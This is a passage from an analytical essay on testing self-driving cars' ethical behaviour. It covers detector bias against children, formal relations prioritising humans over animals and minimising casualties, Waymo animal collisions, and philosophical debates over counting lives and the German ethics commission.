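There is good reason to suspect the detector as a source of unequal treatment. *Bias Behind the Wheel* tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, three recorded in European cities and one in the United States. Four of the detectors find many kinds of object (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) and four specialise in pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). Two people independently labelled the pedestrians' apparent gender and age, and a third settled disagreements. Skin-tone labels came with the American dataset, the only one with enough variety in skin tone to use.

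The table gives average miss rates across the eight detectors. The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Groups compared | Miss rates | Gap | Gap at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.89% and 23.75% | 20.14 points | 25.48 points |
| Women and men | 21.52% and 20.32% | 1.19 points | 3.37 points |
| Dark-skinned and light-skinned people | 29.71% and 30.15% | −0.44 points | −3.16 points |

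The detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, so children were 85% more likely to be missed. Both this study and Tang and colleagues describe the rate for children as "20.14% higher", but the gap is 20.14 percentage points. A rate 20.14% higher than that for adults would be only about 28.5%. At night, the detectors missed 63% of children on average.

The overall gap in missed detections between women and men was not statistically significant, but at night six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women. Skin tone made no significant difference on average, though three of the general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The data included only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, all from one country, so the skin tone results are weak evidence about other countries.

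Small size probably explains much of the age gap, since the researchers found that both children and undetected pedestrians tend to occupy small areas of the image. They didn't compare children with adults of the same size in the image, however, so some of the gap could have another cause. The data also included only 591 children among more than 20,000 pedestrians with age labels. The gap remained significant when the researchers randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults, but doing so couldn't make the sample of children more varied. The tests used single images, and a car that tracks people over many frames, or adds lidar, may find some of the children that a detector misses in one camera image.

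*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) looks at features that earlier studies ignored. It tested eight detectors, including three versions of the newer YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using software to label each person's pose instead of age or gender. The detectors were worse at finding people with their legs together, people with straight arms and people seen from the side. The last result is worrying because someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on. Detection also suffered more when the lower body was hidden than when the head or upper body was. In the swapped-position test, the girl and the woman should therefore be in the same pose and equally visible, or an effect of stride could be mistaken for an effect of age.

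With so many pedestrians, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also report an effect size, Cohen's h:

h = 2(arcsin √MR₁ − arcsin √MR₂)

MR₁ and MR₂ are the two groups' miss rates. The formula gives about 0.43 for age and 0.03 for gender when applied to the averages from *Bias Behind the Wheel*. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

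Software could detect everyone equally well and still treat them unequally in its decisions. In the tests of language models by Yoldas and colleagues, disability was the most consistent source of bias, but the direction of the gender bias depended on the model. Qwen-3 stopped least often for women, while Qwen-3-VL, which processed images, stopped for 35% of the pedestrians it identified as women and 28% of those it identified as men. Testers therefore can't assume that a result from one model holds for related models.

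The researchers noticed that the image model they used to write the scene descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being prompted to. They suggest filtering out such details before the description reaches the driving model. This would make the equal-treatment relation easier to satisfy, but if the filter also removed the word "wheelchair", the driving model would lose information that justifies allowing the pedestrian more time.

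### Causes, and how much inequality to allow

Hölzer calls unequal treatment discrimination only when it is wrongful. It can be wrongful even if nobody intends it, for example if developers neglect a foreseeable risk. He thinks one has to know whether the difference in treatment comes from the sensors, the data or the algorithms before judging a particular case.

Sensors have physical limits, so a small body is harder to detect. Engineers can reduce that disadvantage but not eliminate it. Hölzer adds that a technical cause doesn't justify the disadvantage.

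Data problems are easier to fix in principle. A detector learns less about groups that seldom appear in its training images, and developers cannot correct this unless someone has labelled those groups. According to *PMMA* (2026), which presents a new dataset of people with mobility aids, the widely used driving datasets label pedestrians without recording whether they use a wheelchair, walker or cane. Developers therefore cannot use those labels to calculate how often a detector misses wheelchair users.

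At the level of algorithms, developers can give rare cases more weight in training. They also need to report results separately by group, because good overall accuracy can hide a high miss rate for children, who make up only about 3% of the age-labelled pedestrians in *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

The age gap probably has more than one of these causes. The gap has been public knowledge since 2023, so a developer who now releases a detector without checking how well it finds children can hardly call the risk unforeseeable.

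Since some inequality will remain, Hölzer asks how much of it to permit and leaves the answer to policymakers. Even choosing what to limit is difficult. Compare two of the detectors from *Bias Behind the Wheel*:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 points |

If a rule capped the gap in miss rates between adults and children at 15 percentage points, MGAN would pass and Faster R-CNN would fail, although Faster R-CNN misses far fewer children. A maximum miss rate for every group would avoid that mistake. But if the maximum were 30%, a developer whose detector missed 5% of adults and 26% of children would not have to improve it for children. A regulator could also require developers to narrow the gap wherever they can do so without making detection worse for anyone. Someone would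 still have to choose the maximum, and the equal-treatment formula doesn't indicate what it should be, because it only requires that there be no difference between groups.

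## Human life before animal life

The equal-treatment formula requires a car to ignore differences between people. The principle on animals requires it to respond to a difference, because the car has to protect a person ahead of an animal. Tang and colleagues express this as:

∀ s: c(s) = (hum, pet) → Pr[HUM = 1] < Pr[PET = 1]

Here c(s) gives the types of character in scene s, HUM = 1 means the car chooses to hit a human, and PET = 1 means it chooses to hit a pet. Whenever a scene contains both, the probability of hitting the human must be strictly lower than that of hitting the pet. The formula refers only to pets, but "pet" presumably means any animal, since the principle covers all "other animal life" and the published test used a boar.

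### Why the safest car fails

Suppose a car stops to let a woman and her dog cross the road, so the probability of hitting either is zero. The relation requires the probability of hitting the woman to be lower than that of hitting the dog, so this car violates it, while a car that never hit people but ran over one dog in a thousand would pass.

Tang and colleagues probably meant the formula only for unavoidable collisions, since those are the subject of their paper. But it applies to every scene with a human and a pet in it.

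It is also unclear what the probabilities range over. If the simulator always produces the same outcome for a given scene, each probability is either 0 or 1. The car then passes only if it hits the pet and misses the human, so it fails even when it avoids both.

The probability of hitting the person or the animal can fall between 0 and 1 only if the runs differ, either through variation in the simulator or through small changes that the tester makes to distances, speeds and lighting. The choice of variations affects the verdict. For example, a car might hit the animal in all 80 daytime versions of a scene and the person in all 20 night-time versions. Overall, it hits the person 20% of the time and the animal 80%, so it passes, even though it always hits the person at night. A tester should therefore check each condition separately.

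### A repaired relation

The relation should apply only to scenes where the car has to hit something and could hit the animal alone. Let U(s) mean that the tester has looked for a manoeuvre that misses both and found none, but has found at least one that hits only the animal. Without that last condition, a car could fail for hitting a person whom no manoeuvre would have spared. The relation becomes:

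U(s) → P(H | s) < P(A | s), or P(H | s) = P(A | s) = 0

P(H | s) and P(A | s) are the probabilities of hitting the human and the animal, estimated from repeated runs with small variations. The human and the animal should swap places in half of the runs.

If a collision were unavoidable, the two probabilities could not both be zero. The formula allows for both being zero because the tester's search may have missed a way to avoid the collision, and a car that finds one shouldn't fail. Replacing "<" with "≤" instead would be too lenient, since a car that hit the person half the time and the animal half the time would then pass.

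Even the repaired version is lenient, because it accepts a car that hits the person in 49% of runs and the animal in 51%. A tester who wants to give people real priority can add a cap, such as P(H | s) ≤ 5%. The table shows how four invented cars would do in 100 runs of a scene where the tester believes a collision is unavoidable.

| Invented car | Hits the person | Hits the animal | Original relation | Repaired relation | Repaired, with 5% cap |
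|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a way to stop | 0 | 0 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Always takes the left lane | 50 | 50 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hits the animal somewhat more often | 40 | 60 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Always spares the person | 0 | 100 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If the car never hits the person in 100 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the true hit rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 runs without a hit.

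### The pedestrian and the boar

Instead of hitting a boar, the simulated car hit a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. Tang and colleagues concluded that the system "may not have prioritized the protection of humans".

The controls described earlier, such as swapping the two figures, would help to explain this result. If they showed that the car always swerves left, that would answer a charge of age discrimination, because the car isn't responding to age. It would not excuse the car here, because this principle requires it to respond to the difference between a person and a boar. A car that has no rule about animals therefore fails, as does one that prefers boars.

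To call the result a failure of priority, a tester would need to show that:

- the perception software had detected both figures in time and classified them correctly
- the car could physically have followed a path that hit only the boar
- the planner had that path available and chose another.

If the software had labelled the boar as a pedestrian, the planner's input would have included two people and given it no basis for choosing one path over the other.

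The planner might also have been protecting the people in the car. A boar can be heavier than a person, so a planner that minimised the force of impact could have steered away from it. That would put passengers before pedestrians, which is a different fault from putting boars before humans. Replacing the boar with an equally heavy object would help to distinguish the two faults.

### How much human risk an animal is worth

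On real roads, the choice is mostly between an animal's life and a small risk to people. In Phoenix in December 2025, a dog ran in front of a driverless Waymo taxi. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the taxi slowed and began moving into the next lane to avoid the dog. A car behind hit the taxi, and the taxi's passenger went to hospital with minor injuries.

The original relation is little help in judging this case. The taxi would fail because it hit neither a person nor a pet, which is the wrong reason, since the formula doesn't count injured passengers. Whether the taxi acted wrongly depends on how likely an injury seemed when it began to slow, and on how much risk to people is justified to save a dog.

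One possible answer is "none". Philosophers call this kind of absolute priority "lexical": as Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, defines it, a single violation of the higher requirement is worse than any number of violations of the lower one. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that such views run into trouble as soon as outcomes are uncertain. He considers three ways to handle risk, which would work like this for a car:

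- **Accept no risk.** The car may not brake for a dog if braking adds any risk to a person. There is nearly always some risk, so the car would hardly ever brake for animals.
- **Give people priority only when harm to them is certain.** Harm is almost never certain, so the priority would almost never apply.
- **Set a threshold.** The car may protect the animal if the risk to people stays below, say, 1 in 10,000.

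Huemer objects that, under the threshold, two acts can each be permissible while doing both is not. This is a serious problem for a fleet. If a taxi adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of injuring someone each time it brakes for an animal, each instance is well below the threshold. But a fleet that does this 20,000 times has about an 18% chance of injuring someone, which is far above it. Applying the threshold to the fleet's combined risk would also be odd, because a small company's cars could then brake for dogs while a large company's could not.

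Absolute priority is also awkward to program. Goodall's formula weights severity by probability, so a programmer could make a human death worse than any number of animal deaths by giving it infinite severity. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Smith's example is a doctor choosing between three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should choose the last, but an infinite penalty for death makes all three equally bad. A planner would have the same problem, because every path carries some risk of killing someone.

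Smith's solution, which develops work by the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, starts by scoring different kinds of value separately. A planner could compare the risk to people first and consider animals only when that risk is equal. But two risk estimates are hardly ever exactly equal, so the animal would still almost never matter. Smith therefore also allows the decision-maker to ignore very small risks. To keep this from destabilising the theory, he defines an ignorable risk by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable. This may help philosophers, but testers can count collisions much more easily than they can measure abnormality.

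The main alternative to absolute priority is to give animals a much lower weight:

cost = harm to people + w × harm to animals

If w is 1/10,000, the car may accept up to a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a person to prevent one otherwise certain dog death, or 2 in 10,000 to prevent two. The planner can compare any two paths this way, but enough animals can outweigh a person. No car will meet 10,000 dogs at once, but a fleet that always took the maximum allowed risk would cause about one human death for every 10,000 dogs it saved. Someone who finds that unacceptable can lower w, but any value above zero still trades some human deaths for animal lives.

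The boar scene cannot show which policy a car follows, because a car that gives human life absolute priority and a car that gives animals a little weight should both hit the boar. A tester would have to start with a negligible risk to people and raise it gradually until the car stops avoiding the animal. Repeating the test with two animals would then help distinguish weighting from a fixed risk threshold, since a car that uses weighting should accept more risk to people for two animals than for one.

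Large animals complicate the comparison because hitting one can hurt the people in the car. In May 2026 a Waymo taxi in Burlingame, California, hit a deer at 48 mph with an unbelted passenger inside. The report to NHTSA lists no injuries, but the taxi needed towing. Avoiding the deer would have protected the passenger too. If a car must hit either a pedestrian or a moose, the choice may be between harming the pedestrian and harming the passengers, which a rule that puts humans before animals can't settle. The tester at least has to count harm to occupants as harm to humans.

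### The objection from animal ethics

Animal ethicists can object that absolute priority gives animals' interests almost no weight. Under an absolute rule that covers injuries, as the German code's does, even a one-in-a-billion risk of a person bruising a knee would outweigh a dog's life. *Seen but overlooked*, a paper on animals as stakeholders in AI ethics, describes animals as individuals with interests, such as avoiding pain. It finds an apparent consensus that these interests count at least to some extent, and cites animal-welfare laws as a sign of this. If they count, some harms or risks to people should be small enough to accept for an animal's sake.

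A person can reject the absolute rule without treating dogs and people as equals. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, argues that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species, but also that killing a being with plans for its future is usually worse than killing one without them. Someone with that view could reject the rule and still accept that a car should hit a dog to save a child.

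A defender of the absolute rule might reply that nobody should have to risk injury for the sake of an animal, especially a passenger who never agreed to it. But this argument seems to count against ordinary driving too, which exposes pedestrians to small risks so that other people can get to work sooner. If a company may add a little risk for convenience, it is hard to see why it may not do so to save a dog.

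Defenders of an absolute priority for human life can also cite public opinion, since the preference for humans over pets was among the strongest in the Moral Machine. But its dilemmas compared deaths that were certain to happen, so the results support saving a person's life over a dog's and are little evidence of whether people would accept a tiny risk of injury to save the dog. A better argument is that a car can't measure an animal's interests and a simple rule is easier to check. These are reasons to give human life a very high weight or to set a threshold for acceptable risk, but not to forbid every risk to people for an animal's sake.

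The paper *AI Ethics Guidelines* criticizes the "moral and social invisibility" of animals and argues for including them in such guidelines. The four principles illustrate this criticism, since none of them requires a car to avoid an animal on an otherwise empty road, where doing so may have no downside for people.

Singer and Yip Fai Tse are more hopeful in *AI ethics*, where they call self-driving cars "a potential solution to an old ethical problem" that brings new responsibilities. Human drivers have always killed animals, and a car that reacts faster could kill fewer.

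### What driverless taxis have hit

Little research has examined how these cars affect animals. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers on animals and autonomous machines, including drones and delivery robots. Only nine of them had directly studied interactions between animals and the machines. Crash reports are therefore some of the best evidence available.

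By late 2025 NHTSA had recorded at least 14 collisions between Waymo taxis and animals since 2021, according to a news story reposted on Slashdot. The No Kill Advocacy Center, which campaigns for animals, counted five animal deaths in those collisions. These totals do not show whether the taxis are improving, because the fleet has grown and, as the insurers' research body IIHS notes, NHTSA changed its reporting thresholds in June 2025.

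In several of the 2026 reports, the taxi reacted too late. In Los Angeles in May, one slowed for a domestic animal but hit it at 28 mph, according to the report to NHTSA. In San Francisco in June, another slowed and moved left for a dog that came out from between parked cars, but still hit it, Waymo told NHTSA. Neither report describes a choice between hitting a person and hitting an animal.

A San Francisco case from November 2025 may be different. A Waymo taxi carrying a family hit and killed a small, unleashed dog. What appears to be Waymo's report of the crash to NHTSA gives a speed of 20 mph and doesn't mention any slowing, so the car may have failed to detect the dog or to react to it. Waymo said it was "dedicated to learning from this situation". *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Musk had used the phrase while promoting a Tesla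 update for detecting animals at night. Tesla had reported hitting an animal in Austin the year before.

The best-known case is KitKat, a cat that lived in a San Francisco shop and died under a Waymo taxi in October 2025. Waymo first said the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (Mission Local, 2025). Its later report to NHTSA describes a slower sequence. While passengers were boarding, the cat sat down partly under the front of the taxi. A pedestrian crouched and seemed to reach for it, the cat moved further under, and the pedestrian stepped back. The taxi then drove off and hit the cat with a rear tyre.

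Mission Local later reported that security video showed the cat had been under the car for about 25 seconds. Waymo told The New York Times that it had left the pedestrian out of its first statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. It also confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath.

Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that a human driver would probably have seen the cat go under and known it was still there. Some local readers doubted that a taxi driver would have noticed. A rule about whose life comes first would not have helped, because the cars, according to Cummings, lose track of anything that goes underneath them, "human or animal". A test with a doll under a parked taxi would therefore be more useful here than one with a pedestrian and a boar.

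## Keeping casualties as low as possible

When everyone in danger is human, Tang and colleagues compare numbers of people. Their relation for casualties is:

∀ s: l₁(s) < l₂(s) → Cas(π(s)) ≤ l₁(s)

Here l₁(s) and l₂(s) are the numbers of people in the two lanes of scene s, and Cas(π(s)) is the number of casualties the car causes. If lane 1 has fewer people than lane 2, the casualties must not exceed the number of people in lane 1. The people in the two lanes should be alike in age, gender and skin tone, so that only their numbers differ.

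### One person and four people

With one person in lane 1 and four in lane 2, the car may cause at most one casualty:

| What the car does | Casualties | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes in time and hits nobody | 0 | Pass |
| Hits the person in lane 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Hits all four people in lane 2 | 4 | Fail |
| Drives at the four, but three jump clear | 1 | Pass |
| Clips one person in each lane | 2 | Fail |

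A car that brakes in time passes the test, as it should. The original relation for animals would fail a car that spared everyone. However, a car can also pass if it drives at the larger group and gets lucky.

The limit is too generous when the car has a third option. Suppose there are three people in lane 1, five in lane 2 and nobody on the hard shoulder. A car that hits the three passes, although it could have hit nobody. A stricter relation would compare the car with every other manoeuvre m that the tester can find:

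Cas(π(s)) ≤ Cas(m)

Tang and colleagues don't say whether casualties include the people in the car, which matters in their example of two pedestrians and two passengers. The relation's limit is based only on people in the lanes, so it is zero if nobody is standing where the car would swerve. If passengers don't count as casualties, the car has to swerve and risk their lives. If they do count and the swerve injures them, the car fails whatever it does.

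Whose harm a car takes into account also affects how it drives in ordinary situations. In a simulation in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a car that considered only the risk to itself turned at a T-junction before another road user arrived, while cars that also considered the risk to others did not.

"Casualty" is ambiguous too, since it can mean anyone hurt or only the dead. Suppose a car can brake in a straight line and hit two people at 20 km/h, or swerve and hit one person at 50 km/h. The swerving car is faster because steering hard leaves the tyres less grip for braking. The car that brakes fails the test if every injury counts, even if both people are only bruised, but passes if only deaths count.

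The same ambiguity affected the experiment in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), which put 189 people in a virtual-reality car and made them choose between two lanes. When one lane held one person and the other held a group of two, four or six, at least 177 participants spared the group each time. When the alternative was to drive off a cliff, about half consistently chose the cliff to save even one person. But one participant drove into a group before choosing the cliff for himself, because he thought the car was too slow to kill anyone.

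The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) is prepared to consider programming that would keep the number of people injured or killed as low as possible and choose injury over death. Tang and colleagues' relation does not rank harms by severity.

### When the larger group is the safer choice

Even with a clear definition of a casualty, counting the people in each lane can favour the more dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose one person is standing close to the car in lane 1, while three people further away in lane 2 are hurrying off the road. The car has two options:

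- **Option A, lane 1.** The car has a 90% chance of hitting the one person, who would then have an 80% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72.
- **Option B, lane 2.** The car has a 20% chance of hitting all three people, each of whom would then have a 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Option B is much better in expectation, but if the car takes it and hits the three, it has caused three casualties where the limit is one. Over 100 runs, these would be the expected results for one car that always takes A and another that always takes B:

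| | Always takes A | Always takes B |
|---|---|---|
| People hit | 90 | 60 |
| Deaths | 72 | 30 |
| Violations, if anyone hit is a casualty | 0 | 20 |
| Violations, if only deaths count | 0 | 10 |

The last row assumes that one person's death doesn't make another's more likely. The car that kills more than twice as many people never breaks the relation, because lane 1 has only one person to hit.

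A kills somebody in 72% of runs, compared with only 17.5% for B. B kills three people at once in 2.5% of runs, which A can't do, but it would take an extreme aversion to multiple deaths to justify A for that reason.

The relation is wrong here because it is based on the outcome of a drive, which a planner can't know when it decides. Driving home drunk is a bad decision even if the driver hits no one, and a driver who hits a child running out from behind a van may have been driving carefully. To judge a decision, a tester has to consider how likely each outcome was, given the information the car could have had.

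The tester can estimate this by repeating the scene with slightly different walking speeds and reaction times, and having a scripted driver attempt the other manoeuvre. If B hits the group in about 20% of these runs, the car was right to choose it, even in the runs where someone died. If B hits the group in 70%, it causes 1.05 deaths on average, and A would have been better. The planner's choice may still have been sensible given a prediction of 20%, in which case engineers should correct the prediction software rather than the planner.

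In many dilemmas that researchers show to the public, the outcome of each option is certain, so judging a decision is the same as judging its outcome. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that such trolley problems restrict the agent to a few options and give it perfect knowledge, and doubts that they contribute anything new to programming cars. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends such cases, arguing that a planner needs a measure of how bad each outcome is before it can weigh outcomes by their probability. Simple cases can help build that measure by showing which features of an outcome matter morally, such as whether the car killed someone or only failed to save them.

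Keeling's argument justifies using simple cases to decide what a car should value. But a car that always hits the smaller group would pass every one-against-four test in which the outcomes are certain, and still choose A over B. Tests of how well a car handles uncertainty therefore need scenes with uncertain outcomes.

### Why the German commission resists counting

Most people in the surveys wanted cars to save the larger group. The German commission could accept a general rule, set in advance, that lowers everyone's risk equally, because nobody yet knows whom the rule will harm. But it could not accept sacrificing one person to save several in an actual emergency.

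Suppose a car cannot stop before a crossing with four people on it, and Anna is standing in the next lane. The commission seems to allow a rule that makes the car swerve, provided the rule lowers everyone's risk equally. It also seems to forbid the swerve itself, because Anna was safe until the car turned towards her. But the car is only following the rule, not making a new decision at the crossing.

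The commission comes closest to resolving this with a comparison to airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything it reasonably could to minimise such risks. In the same way, Anna's death could be a wrong even though the programming was permissible. The comparison is weak, however, because the airbag malfunctioned, whereas the car that hits Anna did what its programmers intended.

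The commission's condition of equal risk reduction is also hard to meet. Suppose 100 cars must each hit either one person or a group of four, and half are heading for the lone person. If the cars all stay on course, they kill 50 lone people and 200 people in groups. If they always choose the smaller number, they kill 100 lone people and nobody in a group. Total deaths fall from 250 to 100, but deaths among lone people double. Someone who nearly always walks alone would be worse off under this rule, so it doesn't lower everyone's risk equally.

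A defender of minimizing casualties might reply that the lone walker still gains from automated driving overall, because the cars crash less often than human drivers. That is a good reason to allow the cars, but the walker would be even safer if they crashed just as rarely and didn't steer toward the smaller group.

*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) challenges the broader idea that a rule can be justified by the fact that people don't know what position they will be in. The argument it discusses assumes that everyone is equally likely to end up in any position. In the crossing example, each of the five people then has a 4 in 5 chance of surviving if the car swerves and a 1 in 5 chance if it doesn't, so all five should want it to swerve.

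Hübner and White point out that the same reasoning supports a "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. Whenever two or more patients need different organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to supply the organs. Everyone's chance of survival improves, but hardly anyone would accept this. Better odds for everyone are therefore not enough to justify a rule about whom to kill.

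*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) presents another challenge. Two children, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind. One medicine would leave both with moderately poor sight, worth 0.8 to each on a scale where full sight is 1. Another would give one child full sight and leave the other with very poor sight, worth 0.65, but nobody knows which child would be which. The second medicine gives each child a higher expected value (0.825). But someone who cares enough about the worse-off child would choose the first medicine if they knew which child would lose out, whether it was Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that this person should therefore choose the first medicine now, since the missing information would not change the choice.

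The cases differ because neither medicine harms anyone, but the argument still creates a problem for the commission. If it would be wrong to swerve into Anna, it would presumably be just as wrong to swerve into Ben or Clara. The programmer doesn't know which of them will be there, but knows that the answer would be the same for each. It is then unclear why the rule should be acceptable just because the programmer doesn't know who will be hit.

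The commission could answer that the act is wrong because it singles a person out, and that a programmer who doesn't know who the victim will be singles nobody out. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that ignorance can matter in itself, as it does for someone who enjoys a boat race more without knowing who will win. But the commission would still have to explain why the programmer's ignorance matters to Anna, who dies either way.

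The commission's position is easier to defend when all the potential victims are already in danger. If three people are crossing together and the car can swerve to hit only one, that person would have been hit anyway. The commission leaned towards saving as many people as possible in such cases, though without full agreement. Testers who want the least disputed cases first could start with these.

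### The state's duty to protect life

Kirchmair defends saving the larger group on the basis of the state's duties. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights limits when a state may kill, but also requires it to take reasonable precautions, such as blood alcohol limits for drivers, against deadly risks it knows about. Kirchmair argues that the state also has to decide how cars behave in unavoidable collisions, because it can't leave decisions about life and death to manufacturers.

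If the state requires the car to swerve at the crossing, it shares responsibility for Anna's death, but if it forbids the swerve, four people die whom it could have saved. Choosing at random would also kill more people over many crashes than always swerving. Kirchmair thinks that the duty to protect life may therefore favour the larger group, even when the smaller group is almost certain to die.

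He also rejects the commission's comparison with a hijacked plane, which it took from the Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment. Shooting down the plane deliberately kills passengers whose deaths are practically certain. Road users share similar risks, and a car usually compares chances of avoiding harm rather than certain deaths. If swerving exposes Anna to a 5% risk of death and staying on course is almost certain to kill four people, it seems odd to say the car is trading her life for theirs. *Measure of Morality* (2025) makes the related point that someone whose answer to a trolley problem with uncertain outcomes stays the same whatever the probabilities must be indifferent to benefit and harm.

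Kirchmair finds some support in a case about the siege of a Moscow theatre, where Russian forces used gas that endangered hostages as well as terrorists. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas was compatible with the right to life because the hostages had a real chance of survival. The cases differ, however, because the gas was also meant to save the hostages, as Kirchmair concedes, while swerving towards Anna does not help her.

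He concludes that Article 2 arguably neither requires nor forbids a rule that favours the larger group, and that only a court ruling is likely to settle the matter. His argument also needs to limit which ways of saving people the duty justifies, because a duty to save as many lives as possible could seem to support the survival lottery too.

### Redirecting a threat and using a person

Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson offer two ways to limit the principle of keeping casualties as low as possible. Foot compares the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer away from five people towards one, with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. The driver will kill someone on either track, so it is better to kill one than five. The surgeon would kill one person to avoid letting five die, which Foot considers worse than letting them die.

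Thomson replies that a bystander who diverts the trolley also kills one person to avoid letting five die, yet most people think this is permissible. She suggests that it matters whether someone saves the five by doing something to the threat or to a person.

Swerving towards Anna redirects a threat, the car, away from the four people on the crossing, who would be just as safe if her lane were empty. Now suppose the car's brakes have failed and the next lane is blocked. It can stop only by steering into a cyclist at the edge of the road so that the bicycle jams under its wheels. This uses the cyclist as a brake. One person dies to save four in both cases, so counting casualties doesn't distinguish them.

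A tester can tell whether a car is redirecting a threat or using a person to stop it by removing the one person who would be hit and running each scene again. A car that was redirecting the threat should still swerve into the empty lane. A car that steers towards the edge of the road only when a cyclist is there to stop it is using the cyclist.

This distinction also helps explain the disagreement between Kirchmair and the commission. The Constitutional Court held that shooting down a hijacked plane would treat the passengers as mere instruments, even though shooting it down would work just as well if only hijackers were aboard. On that broader view, a car can treat Anna as an instrument even if it doesn't need her to be there. Mbrice and colleagues also take a broad view. They used a version of their module that always stayed on course to represent Kant's ban on using people, but on Thomson's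 view a car can swerve without using anyone.

Sometimes the threat comes from another vehicle. In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is morally permitted to brake, so minimising harm can't be the only thing that matters. Tang and colleagues' wording happens to allow for this, because it counts only casualties caused by the driving system. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist causes the deaths, so they don't count against the car.

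Hübner and White would let a car redirect a threat to minimise harm among people already involved in the crash, but not drive into uninvolved people, such as a pedestrian on the pavement or a customer in a roadside café, to save others. They offer two definitions of "uninvolved" without choosing between them. It could mean people who would be safe if the car did nothing, or people who are not taking part in traffic and can reasonably expect to be safe where they are. A cyclist in the next lane is uninvolved only under the first definition.

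When Faulhaber and colleagues put one adult on the pavement and two to six in the road in a driving simulator, most participants drove onto the pavement. This shows what people do in a simulator, but it doesn't resolve the objection that the person on the pavement had every reason to feel safe there.

A ban on swerving onto occupied pavements would at least be easy to test. The tester puts four people in the road and one on the pavement, and the car fails if it mounts the kerb. A car that stays on the road passes this test but could fail under the casualty relation, so a tester who accepts the ban must not count the pavement as a lane.

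## Rule-breaking pedestrians and conflicts between the principles

Counting casualties leaves out how people came to be in the car's way, which is all that the fourth relation considers. Tang and colleagues write it as:

∀ s: v₁(s) = True ∧ v₂(s) = False → Pr₁[HUM = 1] > Pr₂[HUM = 1]

Here v₁(s) = True means the pedestrians in lane 1 have broken a traffic rule, and v₂(s) = False means those in lane 2 have not. Pr₁ and Pr₂ are the probabilities that the car hits somebody in lane 1 and lane 2. If only the pedestrians in lane 1 have broken a rule, the car must be more likely to hit somebody in lane 1 than in lane 2.

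Like the relation for animals, this one fails a car that stops for everybody, because both probabilities are then zero, and the same repair works. It also assumes that either everyone in a lane is breaking a rule or no one is. If a father crosses on red with a baby in a pushchair, only the father has broken a rule. The rules also vary by country. Great Britain has no general offence of jaywalking, so a scene that triggers the relation in Berlin may not trigger it in London.

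### The survey about the girl and the elderly woman

The evidence for this relation is a dilemma in which a girl is crossing on red straight ahead and an elderly woman is crossing on green in the next lane. It comes from Liu, Luo and Sheng (2024), *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes*, who wanted to calculate how heavily a car should weigh factors such as harm, the number of people and obedience to traffic law. They put 116 dilemmas to teachers, students and their families, presumably mostly in China, where the researchers work. Each of the 1,006 respondents answered 15, which gives about 130 answers per dilemma. In this dilemma, 86.36% chose to hit the girl, which would fit 114 people out of 132.

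Chance cannot explain a majority that large. But a survey of about 130 teachers, students and relatives is weak evidence for what Tang and colleagues call a "societal consensus", and respondents could choose only between going straight and swerving.

The girl and the woman differ in age and position as well as in whether they obeyed the lights. Age is the lesser problem, because the survey's respondents generally favoured the young, which should have helped the girl. Position matters more, because anyone who simply disliked swerving would also have chosen to hit the girl. A mirrored scene, with the woman ahead of the car, would have helped separate the two explanations, but none of the 40 dilemmas the researchers used to test their models has the scores such a scene would get.

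The same paper contains better evidence from Liu and colleagues' analysis of 1,048,575 Moral Machine responses. (An Excel sheet holds exactly that many rows below a header, so they may have used only the part of the data that fitted.) They report that 80.1% of responses sent the car straight on when the people ahead were crossing illegally, and 74.8% made it swerve when the people ahead were crossing legally. Respondents therefore favoured rule-followers in either position, and the wish to stay on course had only a small effect. But these were forced choices, and only a slim majority of Bigman and Gray's respondents favoured rule-followers when they could choose to disregard whether people were crossing legally.

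### Who created the danger

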